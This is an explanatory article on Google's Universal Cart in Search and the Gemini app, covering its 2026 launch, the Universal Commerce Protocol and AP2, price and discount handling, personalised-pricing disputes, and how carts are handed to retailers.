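# Google's Universal Cart in Search and the Gemini app

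## What Universal Cart is and how it reached shoppers

Universal Cart is a shopping cart built into Google Search and the Gemini app, Google's AI assistant. It holds products from many retailers, whereas most online carts belong to a single shop. A shopper can save a handbag from one retailer and a sweater from another, return to both days later, and then choose whether to pay through Google or on the retailer's own site. Google began rolling out the cart in the United States on 15 October 2026, nearly five months after announcing it.

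Shoppers see the same saved items in Search and the Gemini app. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube*, recounts Google's example of a shopper who saves a Steve Madden handbag in AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers questions in conversation, and later adds a Quince sweater and an Ulta Beauty lip gloss to the same cart in the Gemini app. Google notifies shoppers when a saved product drops in price or comes back into stock, and it shows promo codes in the cart.

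A shopper can pay on Google's pages with Google Pay, the company's payment service, or move the items into a cart on the retailer's site and finish there. Southern (2026), in *Google's Universal Cart Is Live*, called the second option a "one-way handoff". Some retailers support only one of these options, and some support both.

Either way, the retailer remains the merchant of record, the business that is legally the seller and is responsible for the charge, the delivery and refunds. The retailer also sends order confirmations and provides customer support. In June, four months before the launch, Suresh Ganapathy, Google's senior director of consumer shopping products, told Modern Retail that Google was "a matchmaker, not a marketplace" and had no plans to take a cut of purchases (*Google’s Universal Cart will soon be available to Walmart, Target shoppers*, 2026). Rijo pointed out that Google's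 launch post gave no terms for retailers, so the June remark is best read as a statement of Google's plans at the time.

### What appears on the screen

Google illustrated its launch with simulated phone screens, so accounts from people who have used the cart are better evidence of what shoppers see. On an ordinary results page, the cart appears as buttons. Rijo (2026), in *Google Search product panels gain Add to cart and Buy now buttons*, described a phone case search published by the trade publication PPC News Feed on 26 October. A panel beside the results showed an offer from Casely, a phone case seller. The largest button, a solid blue "Visit site", led to the retailer. Two smaller buttons, "Add to cart" and "Buy now", sat side by side beneath it.

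Shoppers open their saved items from a cart icon next to their profile picture at the top right of the page, and a separate tab lists their orders. Glenn Gabe, a search marketing specialist who tried the cart on 17 October, found that clicking "Add to cart" first opened a step for choosing options and sizes, and a second click put the product in the cart. Google Pay already had Gabe's payment details and showed the credit card points the purchase would earn. The cart also works in Google Shopping, the company's product search, according to Barry Schwartz, who edits the trade site Search Engine Roundtable.

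### The services and standards behind the cart

The product listings come from the Shopping Graph, Google's database of products on sale. Search Engine Land reported that it held 60 billion listings in May 2026, up from 50 billion earlier in the year. Retailers submit product data to Google through Merchant Center, where they also set up purchases on Google's pages.

Google Pay makes the payment, while Google Wallet stores the information used for it, such as the shopper's cards. ARY News' *Google unveils Universal Commerce Protocol for AI shopping* (2026) described an arrangement in which Google Wallet also stores shipping details. Google built Universal Cart on Google Wallet, so it can suggest which of a shopper's cards would bring the most benefit on a given purchase.

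Universal Cart is a product for shoppers, distinct from two related technical standards. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is an open standard through which Google's systems and a retailer's systems exchange carts, checkouts and orders without a custom-built link. Both ways of paying from Universal Cart run on it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is narrower and is used to prove that a person authorised a payment made by an AI agent, meaning software that acts on the person's behalf. The names are easy to confuse, and PPC Land, the marketing news site Rijo writes for, has found vendor reports about a "Universal Cart Protocol", which does not exist.

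Google groups all of this under agentic commerce, meaning shopping in which AI software does part of the finding, comparing or buying for a person. Srinivasan (2026), in *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed*, described it as AI completing tasks on people's behalf. By either description, the cart that Google launched in October is a fairly modest example, because the software tracks prices and suggests codes and cards while the shopper still chooses the products and decides when to pay.

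### From AP2 to the launch

Google introduced the parts over about thirteen months, starting with the payment standard, AP2, which was announced on 16 September 2025, according to its website. *Google launches Universal Cart in the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 60 partners, including PayPal and Mastercard, had signed up by then. Google was preparing for sales in which an agent acts for an absent buyer. Its executives told Axios that they expected shoppers and merchants to use many agents from many vendors, all of which would need a trusted way to communicate (*Google's new plan to build trust in AI agents as personal shoppers*, 2025).

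Two months later, on 13 November 2025, Google opened an early form of AI-assisted checkout for the holiday season. PPC Land lists Wayfair, Chewy, Quince and selected Shopify sellers as its first participants. (Shopify supplies the software on which many independent online shops run.)

UCP followed on 11 January 2026, at the US National Retail Federation's conference. Google had developed it with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. PPC Land reported that Target and Walmart turned on checkout in Gemini and AI Mode that day, but ARY News reported on 12 January that Google planned to bring UCP to both services "soon".

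At this point UCP covered checkout but had no cart. Google added one on 19 March. *AI shopping gets simpler with Universal Commerce Protocol updates* (Gupta, 2026) announced it as an optional function that lets AI agents save several items at once from a single store. A UCP cart therefore belongs to one retailer, while Universal Cart is Google's own product and gathers items from many retailers.

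Google announced Universal Cart on 19 May at Google I/O, its annual developer conference. In the accompanying post, *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026), the company said people shop across Google more than a billion times a day. Ganapathy told Modern Retail that people now shop over several days and across multiple devices and retailers, so a cart that works across all of these would help them manage a disjointed process. On 20 May, Google presented the same plan to retailers and advertisers. Google's *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026) describes the cart, UCP and AP2 together as the basis of the company's approach to agentic commerce.

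That month Google also extended checkout from AI Mode to standard search results, so well before October shoppers could buy from certain retailers without leaving Google. The October launch added a cart where shoppers could keep products from different shops until they were ready to choose among them.

### The launch and the retailers in it

Ganapathy (2026), in *An intelligent new shopping cart*, announced the launch on 15 October. Google said shoppers could use the new checkout to buy products from Nike, Sephora, Target, Ulta Beauty, Walmart, Wayfair and "many Shopify merchants", which it did not name. Schwartz (2026), in *Universal Cart Launches In Google Search*, listed the same six retailers and noted that the launch came just before the holiday shopping season. All six had been on Google's list in May, when the company also named Fenty and Steve Madden as examples of Shopify merchants.

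Shoppers can use the cart's checkout features at these retailers, but they can save products from others too. Ganapathy told Modern Retail that shoppers can add a retailer's products without the retailer doing anything, and that UCP, which is free to adopt, is for retailers that want a smoother checkout on Google. The names Google published do not cover every retailer with checkout. Casely was not among them, but by late October its phone case had a "Buy now" button.

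### What Google promised in May and what it launched in October

The retailers matched the May announcement, but the date and the reach of the cart did not.

| | Announced on 19 May 2026 | Launched on 15 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Search and the Gemini app (US) | "This summer" | Rollout began on 15 October |
| YouTube | To follow, with no date | Not in the launch |
| Gmail | To follow, with no date | Not in the launch |
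| Warnings about products that do not work together | Part of the cart | Not in Google's launch description |

Google had said in May that people would be able to add products while watching a YouTube video or reading their email. It planned to add those two services after Search and Gemini, so it missed no deadline by leaving them out in October. But Google did not mention either service in its launch post, and Rijo observed that the company had not said whether it still planned to add them, had delayed them or had dropped them. As of early December 2026, there was no news of the cart reaching YouTube or Gmail. Google also plans to let people buy through UCP from shopping ads on YouTube, but that checkout feature is separate from the cart.

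The compatibility warnings in the last row of the table were among the more ambitious ideas in the May announcement. Google gave the example of a person building a first custom PC with parts from several retailers. The cart would flag incompatible parts and suggest alternatives. The October launch post does not mention these warnings, so Google has not confirmed that shoppers can use them today, but the post is short and may have omitted a feature that exists.

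### When shoppers got the cart

Google rolled out the cart gradually, and observers disagree by a week about when most people had it. Schwartz wrote on 23 October that the rollout had started a few days after the announcement, and that most people saw the cart from the Friday through the weekend. Rijo calculates those dates as 16 to 18 October. PPC News Feed reported on Monday 26 October that the cart had "now rolled out widely" and that users had begun to notice it "last Friday", which would be 23 October.

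The earlier dates are better supported. Gabe posted on Saturday 17 October that the cart had appeared that morning, which is a first-hand observation, though of only one account. PPC News Feed credited Gabe and Schwartz for its information, so its "last Friday" may well be the Friday Schwartz meant, counted from the wrong week. Google has published neither a completion date nor the share of US users who can see the cart.

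## How the cart saves products, tracks prices and finds discounts

Most of what a shopper sees in Universal Cart comes from retailers' own product lists. The Casely phone case that appeared in Google's results in October is a good example because the published search shows its price, discount and stock status together.

### How a product reaches the results page

Retailers usually supply Merchant Center with a feed, a file that gives each product's name, description, price and image. Brands can use a similar service called Manufacturer Center. Data from both services goes into the Shopping Graph, and Google's *Sources of shopping info* says the company may then use it in Search, ads, YouTube and AI features.

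Google also collects product information from the web. When the Shopping Graph held 35 billion listings, Google said that some updates came from what retailers and brands publish online. A retailer can help by labelling its pages with Schema.org markup, a standard set of labels that lets software recognise a price or a product name. Markup is easier to set up than a feed, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Shopping & Merchant Center Interview With Irina Tuduce*, but it gives the retailer less control over when Google refreshes the data.

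The Casely offer appeared in a side panel headed "All stores". Rijo describes an iPhone case at $59.50, down from $70, with the label "In stock online", a rating of 4.6 out of 5, free delivery and 30-day returns. Further down, a "What to know" section summarised the product and listed pros and cons from reviews.

The panel's "Visit site" button needs only a page to link to, and "Add to cart" needs no setup by the retailer, but "Buy now" needs the retailer's agreement for each product. Google says on its checkout help page that it shows a "Buy" button only on listings with an attribute called native_commerce, which the retailer uses to mark a product as eligible. If the retailer leaves this field blank, Google treats the product as ineligible.

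Google's *Prepare your Merchant Center account* excludes some products from the "Buy now" button: subscriptions, used and refurbished goods, pre-orders, final-sale items and anything that needs a custom design, such as an engraving. Under these rules, Casely could sell a standard case through the button but not a monogrammed one. A shopper's cart can therefore hold products that Google's checkout will not accept.

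### Saving one version of the product

Glenn Gabe found that when a shopper clicks "Add to cart", Google may first ask for a size or colour. The choice affects the later steps because a blue case can sell out while the black one stays in stock, and retailers often charge different prices for different versions.

Google also requires the product ID in the retailer's feed to match the one the retailer's checkout system expects, so that both companies are referring to the same item. If the IDs differ, the retailer can add a second ID to the feed, which Google will use for purchases.

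The case then appears in the shared cart. Retailers, including Casely, cannot see a saved cart until the shopper moves it to their site.

### Price and stock alerts

Google starts monitoring a product as soon as a shopper saves it. In May, Google promised to report price drops, show price history and tell shoppers when an item is back in stock. In their accounts of the launch, EconoTimes' *Google Brings Universal Cart to Search and Gemini in U.S. Rollout* (2026) and Constantin both list price and restock alerts, but neither mentions price history.

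Price alerts require an earlier price to compare with the current one, and restock alerts require the stock status of the exact version the shopper chose. In its May announcement, Google did not say how often it checks prices and stock, or how far a price must fall before it alerts the shopper.

Google has published instructions for a similar, older feature called Track Price. A signed-in shopper opens a product, taps "Track price", picks a size or colour and can set a target price. When the price falls below the target, Google sends a phone notification and an email. Google also sends some alerts about products that shoppers haven't tracked but have shown interest in through their activity. Universal Cart may work similarly, since Schwartz wrote that its price notifications depend on the user's shopping history as well as the cart's contents.

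It is also unclear whether an alert for a case saved from Casely would cover only Casely's price or the price at any retailer. Shopping Insights, a related feature in Google's Chrome browser, sends an email if the price of a product drops on any site. If Universal Cart does the same, a retailer could persuade a shopper to save a product and then lose the sale to a competitor. PPC Land's *Google's Universal Cart may quietly kill coupon and deal sites* (2026) raised a version of this risk in May, for retailers whose products shoppers can save but cannot buy on Google.

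The Chrome feature also shows what price history could look like. Google's *About Shopping Insights notifications on Chrome* describes a chart of prices over the past 90 days and a typical price range across stores, both drawn from Merchant Center data. Such a chart would help a shopper judge the Casely offer. If the case had cost about $60 for most of that period, a discount from $70 to $59.50 would be much less of a bargain than it looked. All six phone cases in a "deals" grid on the same results page carried a "15% OFF" badge, so the badge alone did little to help a shopper judge an offer.

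### How the $70 case came to $59.50

The panel showed the full calculation:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base price | $70.00 |
| Code FALL15 (15% of $70.00) | −$10.50 |
| Delivery | $0.00 |
| Total before tax | $59.50 |

A note beside the code read "Expires in 10 days". Google showed the reduced total before checkout began, so it most likely got the code from data Casely supplied.

Google's *Promo codes and discounts overview*, a guide for retailers' developers, describes two sources of discounts. Google takes some offers from the retailer's Merchant Center feeds and applies them automatically. Shoppers type in the rest, such as a code from a marketing email, up to ten per checkout.

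In both cases the retailer makes the final decision. When a shopper starts a checkout or changes a code, Google sends a request to the retailer's server. The server checks each code, ignoring capitalization, and replies with the valid discounts and the amount of each. If a code fails, Google requires the retailer to send a warning that gives the reason, for example that the code has expired or cannot be combined with another, so that a shopper who expected to pay $59.50 finds out why the total is now $70.00.

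Some discount codes work only for certain people. The guide lists one error for shoppers who have not signed in and another for those who do not qualify.

The guide also says that if a discount covers several products, the retailer must divide it among them in shares that add up exactly to the total. For two Casely cases at $70 each, a 15% code would take off $21.00, or $10.50 per case. A $10 discount on three equally priced items can't be split into shares of $3.33, which add up to $9.99, so one share has to be $3.34.

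### Can Google find codes that retailers have not supplied?

Gabe asked in May why anyone would still visit a coupon site if Universal Cart found the best deals and applied them automatically. Tracey Poland, who specialises in Google's business listings, replied that coupon sites would stay relevant until every online shop had joined the cart. Gabe thought the sites would struggle anyway if Google's software could find coupon codes itself.

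Google's developer guide supports Poland's view, at least for purchases on Google's pages. It doesn't mention searching the web for discount codes, so shoppers will have to type in any code that a retailer shares only with newsletter readers or a coupon site. Because the guide is about checkout, Google could still show codes from other sources in the cart itself, but nothing published so far suggests that it does.

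In covering the launch, Schwartz wrote that Google adds available discount codes automatically, while Constantin and EconoTimes wrote only that the cart shows them. Both can be true, since Google applies the offers in a retailer's feed but leaves the shopper to enter any others.

### What can go out of date

People may keep a product in the cart for weeks, and the facts about it can change during that time. Three of these facts matter most in the Casely example.

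The discount code is the most predictable of these. If PPC News Feed took its screenshot on 26 October, the day it published the search, FALL15 would have expired around 5 November. A shopper who came back in mid-November would then have had to pay $10.50 more, unless Casely had started a new offer.

The price can change without notice. If Casely raised it to $75 while the code still worked, the discount would become $11.25 and the total $63.75. Until Google received the new price, its panel would still show $59.50, which is $4.25 too low. Stock information can also be out of date, so a shopper might get an alert about a case that has already sold out again.

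Search Engine Roundtable lists several causes of such mismatches, including outdated feeds, data errors and delays before Google's software next reads the retailer's page. PPC Land (2026) reported that in November 2025 the Shopping Graph held more than 50 billion listings, of which 2 billion, or about 4%, received hourly updates. Many of the others may rarely change, but Google does not check every product every hour.

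The cart's accuracy therefore depends largely on retailers, who need to update prices and stock levels whenever these change and remove offers when they end. They must also keep their return policy current in Merchant Center, including the cost and time limit for returns, because Google refers to it on the checkout screen. In April, Google advised retailers to move to its Merchant API, which lets a retailer's software send product data directly to Google, and called real-time stock information critical for agentic commerce.

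Google could also get current product details directly from retailers when it needs them. Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands UCP With Cart, Catalog, Onboarding* describes a UCP function called Catalog that lets AI agents do this. Google did not say in its Universal Cart announcement whether the cart uses Catalog to check saved items. If it does, a slow feed would matter less for retailers that support Catalog.

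### Suggesting a card

To suggest a card, Google needs information about the shopper as well as the product. Google said in May that the cart would take into account card perks, loyalty schemes and retailers' offers, along with the cards saved in Google Wallet.

On a $59.50 purchase, a card that pays 1% back would earn about $0.60, and one that pays 3% would earn about $1.79. The calculation is simple, but finding the right rate is harder because many cards pay more only at certain kinds of shop or up to a spending limit. Google did not explain in its announcement where it gets these rates or how it compares points with cash. The cart can suggest a better card only if the shopper has saved it in Google Wallet.

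Gabe saw one card's points in Google Pay, which supports part of the claim. But Gabe did not report seeing a comparison of several cards that recommended the best one.

### Checking whether computer parts fit together

In May, Google promised compatibility warnings. PPC Land gave the example of a processor that does not fit the chosen motherboard, the main circuit board that connects the other parts.

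There is still no good evidence that shoppers can use this feature. Google's launch post and the accounts by EconoTimes and Constantin provide none, and nobody appears to have published a test with PC parts.

The feature would need much more detailed data than a price alert does. A processor has to match the motherboard's socket, the memory has to be the right type, and the power supply has to provide enough power for all the parts. One retailer might include these facts in a product description, while another might omit some or get them wrong. Other necessary details are not in the listing. For example, some motherboards accept a newer processor only after a software update, and a buyer cannot always tell which software version a boxed board has.

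Google could build such a check by storing the specifications in a database and applying fixed rules, for example that the socket names must match. This is reliable when the data is complete, but someone has to write rules for every kind of product. Alternatively, a Gemini model could read the descriptions and judge whether the parts fit. A model could cover many more products, including ones nobody planned for, but it could also misread a description or report a problem that doesn't exist. PPC Land inferred from Google's example that the cart has some understanding of how its items relate to each other. Google described the check as "intelligent reasoning" but did not say which method it uses, what products it covers or how often it is right.

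An easy way to test the compatibility warnings would be to save an AMD processor and a motherboard made for Intel chips, from two different shops, and see whether the cart flags the mismatch. A missed warning would be especially annoying because the buyer might have to return the parts to several retailers under different policies. The test should also include parts that do fit, since false warnings would waste shoppers' time and lose retailers sales.

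### What the Gemini models do

Google said in May that the cart's work "all runs on our Gemini models" and would improve as the models did. It did not say which tasks the models perform, and several of the cart's functions do not seem to need them.

Ordinary software can send a price alert by comparing two prices, and a restock alert by detecting a change in a product's status. Google's Track Price already sends price alerts, and its instructions do not mention Gemini. Discounts at checkout come from the retailer's server, which has to follow exact rules. A language model would add little to any of these tasks, and a better model would not correct a price the retailer forgot to update.

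Models are more useful where the software has to interpret text. Google lists review summaries, buying guidance and product recommendations among the AI features that use the Shopping Graph, so a model probably wrote the pros and cons in the Casely panel. In the Gemini app, a model also has to interpret a shopper's request before it can show products to save. Suggesting a replacement for an unsuitable PC part would be a similar task, because the software would have to identify what the buyer wanted the first part to do.

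Machine learning also powers the Shopping Graph, Google's product database, according to Google's older post, but the term covers much simpler systems than Gemini. Google hasn't given enough detail to tell how much of the cart depends on its newest models and how much is conventional shopping software.

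## Whether personal data could change what a shopper pays

Critics argued in January 2026, months before Universal Cart launched, that Google and retailers could use what they know about shoppers to charge some people more. Google rejected the claim. The critics objected to plans in UCP's documents and did not point to anyone who had paid a higher price. But Google's denial does not settle the question, because the company already runs advertising tools that give some shoppers a lower price than others for the same product.

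### Four practices with different effects

Much of the argument came from confusing different sales practices with one another. Suppose a shop sells headphones for $100, and Ana and Ben each want a pair.

| Practice | Ana pays | Ben pays |
|---|---|---|
| One price for all | $100 | $100 |
| Selective discount | $100 | $80, through an offer that only Ben sees |
| Upselling | $100 | $140, for a better model that the shop recommends |
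| Personal surcharge | $100 | $115, for the same headphones as Ana |

Critics call it "surveillance pricing" when a seller uses data about an individual buyer to set that buyer's price. The personal surcharge is the clearest case. Upselling is different because Ben gets a better product and could still have bought the $100 pair. It becomes a problem if the shop knows that Ben rarely compares models and puts the cheaper one where he is unlikely to find it.

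Selective discounts are harder to judge, because a shop can produce the same two prices with a discount or a surcharge. It can set a normal price of $100 and take $20 off for Ben, or set a normal price of $80 and charge Ana $20 extra. Ana pays $100 and Ben pays $80 either way, but most people would object more to the surcharge.

### The dispute of January 2026

Google announced UCP on 11 January. That day, Lindsay Owens, who runs the consumer economics think tank Groundwork Collaborative, wrote on X that the plan included "personalized upselling", which meant analysing people's chats with Google's AI to overcharge them. PPC Land reported that Owens feared Google would combine search history, AI conversations and retailers' own data, and that the first post drew 456,200 views. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, shared the posts and accused Google of helping retailers "trick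 you into spending more money".

Google replied on 13 January. As Search Engine Journal's *Google: AI Mode Checkout Can't Raise Prices* recounts, the company made three points:

- Retailers may not show higher prices on Google than on their own sites.
- Upselling means showing people premium products, and has nothing to do with overcharging.
- Direct Offers, a pilot scheme for discounts in AI Mode, can lower a price or add a benefit such as free shipping, but cannot raise a price.

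According to Storyboard18, a spokesperson also told TechCrunch that Business Agent, which lets shoppers chat with a brand in Search, cannot use an individual's data to change a retailer's prices.

Steven Liss, who described running millions of ads in AI search, defended upselling in the same thread on X. Liss argued that if an AI answer recommends one brand, an ad for a direct competitor contradicts it, but an ad for a related or better product does not. Owens replied that UCP's "proposed eventual capabilities" seemed to go further than that. Google and Owens could both be right, because Google was describing its current rules and Owens was asking what the system would make possible later.

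### What UCP's documents allow

Owens's phrase came from the Universal Commerce Protocol's *Roadmap*, which still lists "native cross-sell and upsell modules" as upcoming. (Cross-selling means offering a related product, such as a case for the headphones.) The modules would let businesses make "personalized recommendations and upsells based on user context". This wording fits Google's explanation because it concerns which products people see, but it also supports part of Owens's complaint because information about the shopper would shape the recommendations.

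The roadmap includes a note that it is not a commitment to deliver any feature. It also lists loyalty benefits as upcoming, although the Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) specification dated 25 August already includes a loyalty extension, so the roadmap is a poor guide to what exists now.

Retailers may be able to upsell from chat data without a special module. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Catalog Capability*, the function for searching a retailer's products, has an optional field called "intent". An AI assistant can use it to tell the retailer what the shopper wants, and one of the examples is a gift under $50. The retailer may use this for relevance, recommendations and personalisation. A shop that learns of a $50 budget could put a $48 candle above an equally suitable $30 one. Google has not said whether Universal Cart sends this field.

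The specification does not list pricing as a use of "intent". Prices can change based on "eligibility" claims, such as loyalty scheme membership, which go in a separate field and must not identify the person.

The strongest support for Owens appeared after the dispute. The August version of Universal Commerce Protocol's *Identity Linking Capability* (2026), which covers connecting a shopper's account at a shop to a service such as Google, lists "personalized pricing" as an example of what a signed-in shopper can get. The developers probably had discounts in mind, since their sample message invites people to sign in for member pricing, but they don't define the term or limit it to lower prices. A retailer's server could return a price of $115 for Ben without breaking the standard, so only Google's rules or the law could protect him.

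### What the price-matching rule prevents

Google's rule for retailers is stricter than its January statement suggested. A retailer must show the same price in its Google listing and on the product page that the listing opens. In *How to fix: Inaccurate price status*, Google also tells retailers not to change the price on that page because of a shopper's location, cookies, browser, device "or any other factor". The price at checkout may not be higher than the price on the product page, according to Google's *How to fix: Inaccurate prices*.

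If the headphone shop follows these rules, Ben sees the same $100 price on Google, on the product page and at checkout. The rules therefore forbid a personal surcharge for shoppers who arrive from Google.

Enforcement is harder. Google's reviewers compare listings with product pages, email the retailer about any mismatch and set a deadline for fixing it. They can also block the products. This works well for an outdated price that every visitor can see. A reviewer is much less likely to notice that the shop charges $115 only when Ben signs in, because the reviewer doesn't have Ben's account or browsing history.

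The January statement also has a gap. If the shop listed the headphones at $100 on Google and charged Ben $115 on its site, it would break the matching rule but not the ban that Google cited against Owens, because the price on Google would be the lower one. The rules also appear not to cover prices in the retailer's own app or for products it doesn't list on Google. Since UCP is an open standard, other companies' shopping assistants can use it without adopting Google's price policy.

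Google also allows several kinds of discount that only some shoppers get. A discount in a listing's ordinary price field must be open to everyone in the country, but retailers can offer members a lower price through a separate loyalty field. Google's *Merchant Center product data specification update 2025* (2025) required retailers to keep member prices out of the ordinary price field from 1 July 2025, even for schemes that are free to join.

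Another exception is a tool that Google itself runs. *About automated discounts in Merchant Center* explains how Google's AI picks products to discount and sets their prices in Shopping ads. In its example, a retailer sells a product for $100 and sets a minimum of $70, and the AI can choose any price from $70 to $95. People who click the ad see the reduced price on the retailer's page and at checkout. If the AI chose $85, Ben could click the ad and pay $85 while Ana, who went straight to the shop's site, paid $100.

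Google bases these prices on factors such as demand, the season and the retailer's costs. Its list of factors, which it describes as partial, doesn't include data about individual shoppers. On that description, a shopper pays less for having clicked an ad, regardless of who they are.

### How Direct Offers chooses who gets a discount

Direct Offers comes closer to personal pricing. A retailer enters an offer, such as 20% off, in its advertising settings, and Google's AI decides when to show it. Srinivasan gave the example of a person who asks AI Mode for a stylish, easy-to-clean rug for a busy dining room. Google finds suitable rugs as usual, and a retailer can add a discount, labelled "Sponsored deal", to win the sale.

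In posts quoted by Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Direct Offers Ads & Universal Commerce Protocol* (2026), Ginny Marvin, who speaks for Google Ads, told advertisers that they would not have to guess "who needs a discount" because the AI would judge from the shopper's intent and market conditions. CEW UK's *Google pilots AI-powered ‘Direct Offers’ for retailers* reported that these signals include people's conversations and clicks. Google therefore uses chat data to decide who sees a lower price, but not to raise prices.

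Google's claim that the scheme cannot raise prices is true in the sense that nobody pays more than the advertised price. If the rug is advertised at $400, a shopper who gets a 20% discount pays $320, and one who doesn't get the offer pays $400.

Over time, though, retailers that can discount selectively might change their normal prices. If half of buyers pay a discounted $320 for a rug and half pay the normal $400, the retailer earns an average of $360 per rug, the same as if it charged everyone $360. Compared with that single price, buyers who get the discount save $40 and the others pay $40 more. There is no public evidence that retailers have raised their normal prices because of Direct Offers, but Google's ban on higher prices would not stop them, as long as the price on Google matched the one on their site.

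In January, Marvin promised that the AI would never "invent" a deal and would use only the retailer's product data and promo codes. Google has since given the AI a larger role. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026), published on 20 May, said that Gemini would soon build deals for a specific search, such as bundles of products. Retailers supply the products and set limits, including on the value of the offers, according to Google's *Direct Offers*. A bundle can save people money, but it makes prices harder to compare. Buying a $400 rug and a $60 rug pad together for $380 saves $80, but someone who needed only the rug would do better with 20% off, which would bring it to $320.

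### Cart data and consent

A saved cart would be very useful for deciding who needs a discount. If Ben saved the headphones three weeks ago and opens every price alert, he is probably waiting for a lower price. Ana, who buys within the hour, would have paid $100 without a discount. Retailers cannot see saved carts, but Google could use them to tell these shoppers apart.

Under its general privacy policy, Google collects data on people's purchases and may use their activity for recommendations and, depending on their settings, personalised ads. It promises not to give advertisers information that identifies someone, such as a name or email address, unless the person asks it to. That promise limits what a retailer learns about Ben but does not stop Google from choosing which offer he sees. When Google presented Universal Cart to retailers in May, it did not say whether saved products would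 influence ads or Direct Offers. Google says it uses Wallet data for a narrower purpose, to make the card suggestions.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) gives shoppers little control over whether their personal data affects prices. The August version of its *Buyer Consent Extension* (2026) defines four standard purposes a retailer can record consent for: analytics, marketing, remembering preferences, and the sale or sharing of personal data. Pricing isn't one of them, although a retailer may add its own purposes. If a shopper refuses marketing emails, the retailer has no record of whether they accept personalised prices unless it has added a purpose for pricing.

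The retailer also sets the default answers, and the shopping service decides which choices to show. In one example, the retailer has switched on consent for remembering preferences and personalising the shopping experience before the shopper chooses anything. The August version requires a label showing whether an answer came from the retailer or the shopper, but UCP only passes the answer along. The April version of Universal Commerce Protocol's *Buyer Consent Extension* (2026) stated that the protocol does not enforce consent.

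Owens had raised a related objection in January, about the screen where people link their accounts. The original version of Universal Commerce Protocol's *Identity Linking Capability* (2026) advised that "scope complexity should be hidden in the consent screen". A scope is a permission, and Google said the sentence meant grouping related permissions. The rest of the passage supports Google's explanation, since it suggests showing one line about managing checkouts instead of six separate actions.

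But the same document advised asking people for every permission UCP might require, even ones the retailer did not support, which was a better reason for concern. The developers removed both pieces of advice in the August version. Services must now request only the permissions they intend to use, and retailers should group them "intelligibly".

### Which laws would apply

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires a business to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Violations carry fines of up to $1,000 each. The law does not ban personalised prices, so the headphone shop could still charge Ben $115 in New York if it displayed the notice. How the law treats Direct Offers is less clear, because the retailer sets the discount while Google's AI decides who sees it.

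The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has studied surveillance pricing. Its staff reported in January 2025 that retailers can tailor prices using many kinds of behaviour, including which products people leave in an online cart without buying. The study covered companies that supply pricing tools, and it created no new rules for retailers or for Google. PPC Land also mentions an FTC investigation of Google and Amazon that began in September 2025, but it concerns what they told advertisers about ad prices.

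## How the cart connects to a retailer and hands over items

Before a shopper can move a saved product to a retailer's site, Google's software has to find the retailer's systems, check which functions they support and send them the items to put in the cart. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) standardizes these steps for every retailer.

### Why one standard takes less work

Retailers' systems store products, prices and carts in different formats. Without a common standard, a company that runs a shopping service has to build a separate connection to each retailer. Handa and Gupta, who both lead commerce teams at Google, called this the "N x N integration bottleneck" in *Under the Hood* (2026).

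Linking each of 10 shopping services separately to each of 1,000 retailers would take 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 connections. If they all followed one standard, each company would build its own side once, for a total of 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 pieces of software. An eleventh service would then need one more piece of software instead of 1,000 more connections.

In practice the saving is smaller. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a rival standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025, so a retailer that wants to sell through both ChatGPT and Google may have to build two systems. If all 1,000 retailers did so, the total would be 2,010, still far below 10,000. UCP also doesn't reduce the number of approvals. If each of the 10 services tests every retailer before letting it in, as Google does, there would still be 10,000 approvals.

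### The profile on a retailer's website

A retailer that supports UCP publishes a file called a UCP profile at /.well-known/ucp on its website. Every such retailer uses the same location, so a shopping service knows where to look. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) specification of 8 April, the file lists the retailer's UCP version, the address for requests, the payment methods it accepts and the functions it offers, called capabilities. It also contains public keys, which other companies can use to check that a signed message came from that retailer.

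In UCP, the company that offers these functions is the "business" and the company that uses them is the "platform". In Universal Cart, the retailer is the business and Google is the platform.

Each capability's name begins with the web domain of whoever defined it, with the parts of the domain in reverse order. The official cart is dev.ucp.shopping.cart, and the owner of example.com could name an add-on com.example.gift_wrap. The August version of the Universal Commerce Protocol specification requires platforms to check that a capability's technical description comes from a matching domain, and to reject the capability if it does not. This stops anyone else from passing off their own cart as the official one. The check proves only who published the capability, so the platform still has to decide whether to trust that company.

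Google also has a profile, and it sends the profile's address with each request in a line called UCP-Agent. The retailer's server downloads the profile, or uses a saved copy, and compares it with the retailer's own.

### How the two sides agree on functions

The retailer's server makes the comparison in four steps:

1. It keeps the capabilities that both profiles list under the same name.
2. For each of these, it picks the latest version that both sides list. If they share no version, it drops the capability.
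3. It drops any extension whose parent capability is missing. An extension is an optional addition to another capability, such as discounts for a cart. If an extension can attach to several parents, one is enough.
4. It repeats the third step until nothing more drops out, because an extension can have extensions of its own.

Take a pottery shop that has switched off its UCP checkout for repairs but forgotten to remove delivery options from its profile. It also uses a gift-wrapping extension from an outside software company. A shopping service contacts it, and their lists look like this:

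| Capability | Pottery shop's versions | Shopping service's versions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 8 April | 8 April | Active |
| Checkout | Not listed | 8 April | Dropped, because the shop does not list it |
| Delivery options (extends checkout) | 8 April | 8 April | Dropped, because checkout has gone |
| Discounts (extends cart or checkout) | 8 April | 8 April | Active, because the cart remains |
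| Gift wrapping (extends cart) | 1 May, 1 July, 1 September | 1 May, 1 July | Active in the 1 July version |

The shop lists the active capabilities in its reply. These let the service create a cart with discounts and gift wrapping, but not request delivery options. The shop also has a newer September version of gift wrapping, but the service doesn't support it.

If the comparison fails because the shop cannot download the service's profile or does not support the version of UCP the service uses, the shop returns an ordinary web error. If it fails because the two sides have no capability in common, the shop sends a normal reply containing an error message, since both systems worked as they should. In either case, the shop can include a link to its website so the shopper can continue there.

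### Why the version matters

UCP versions are identified by date. The newest is dated 25 August, but Google's *Cart API* guide asks retailers to support the 8 April version.

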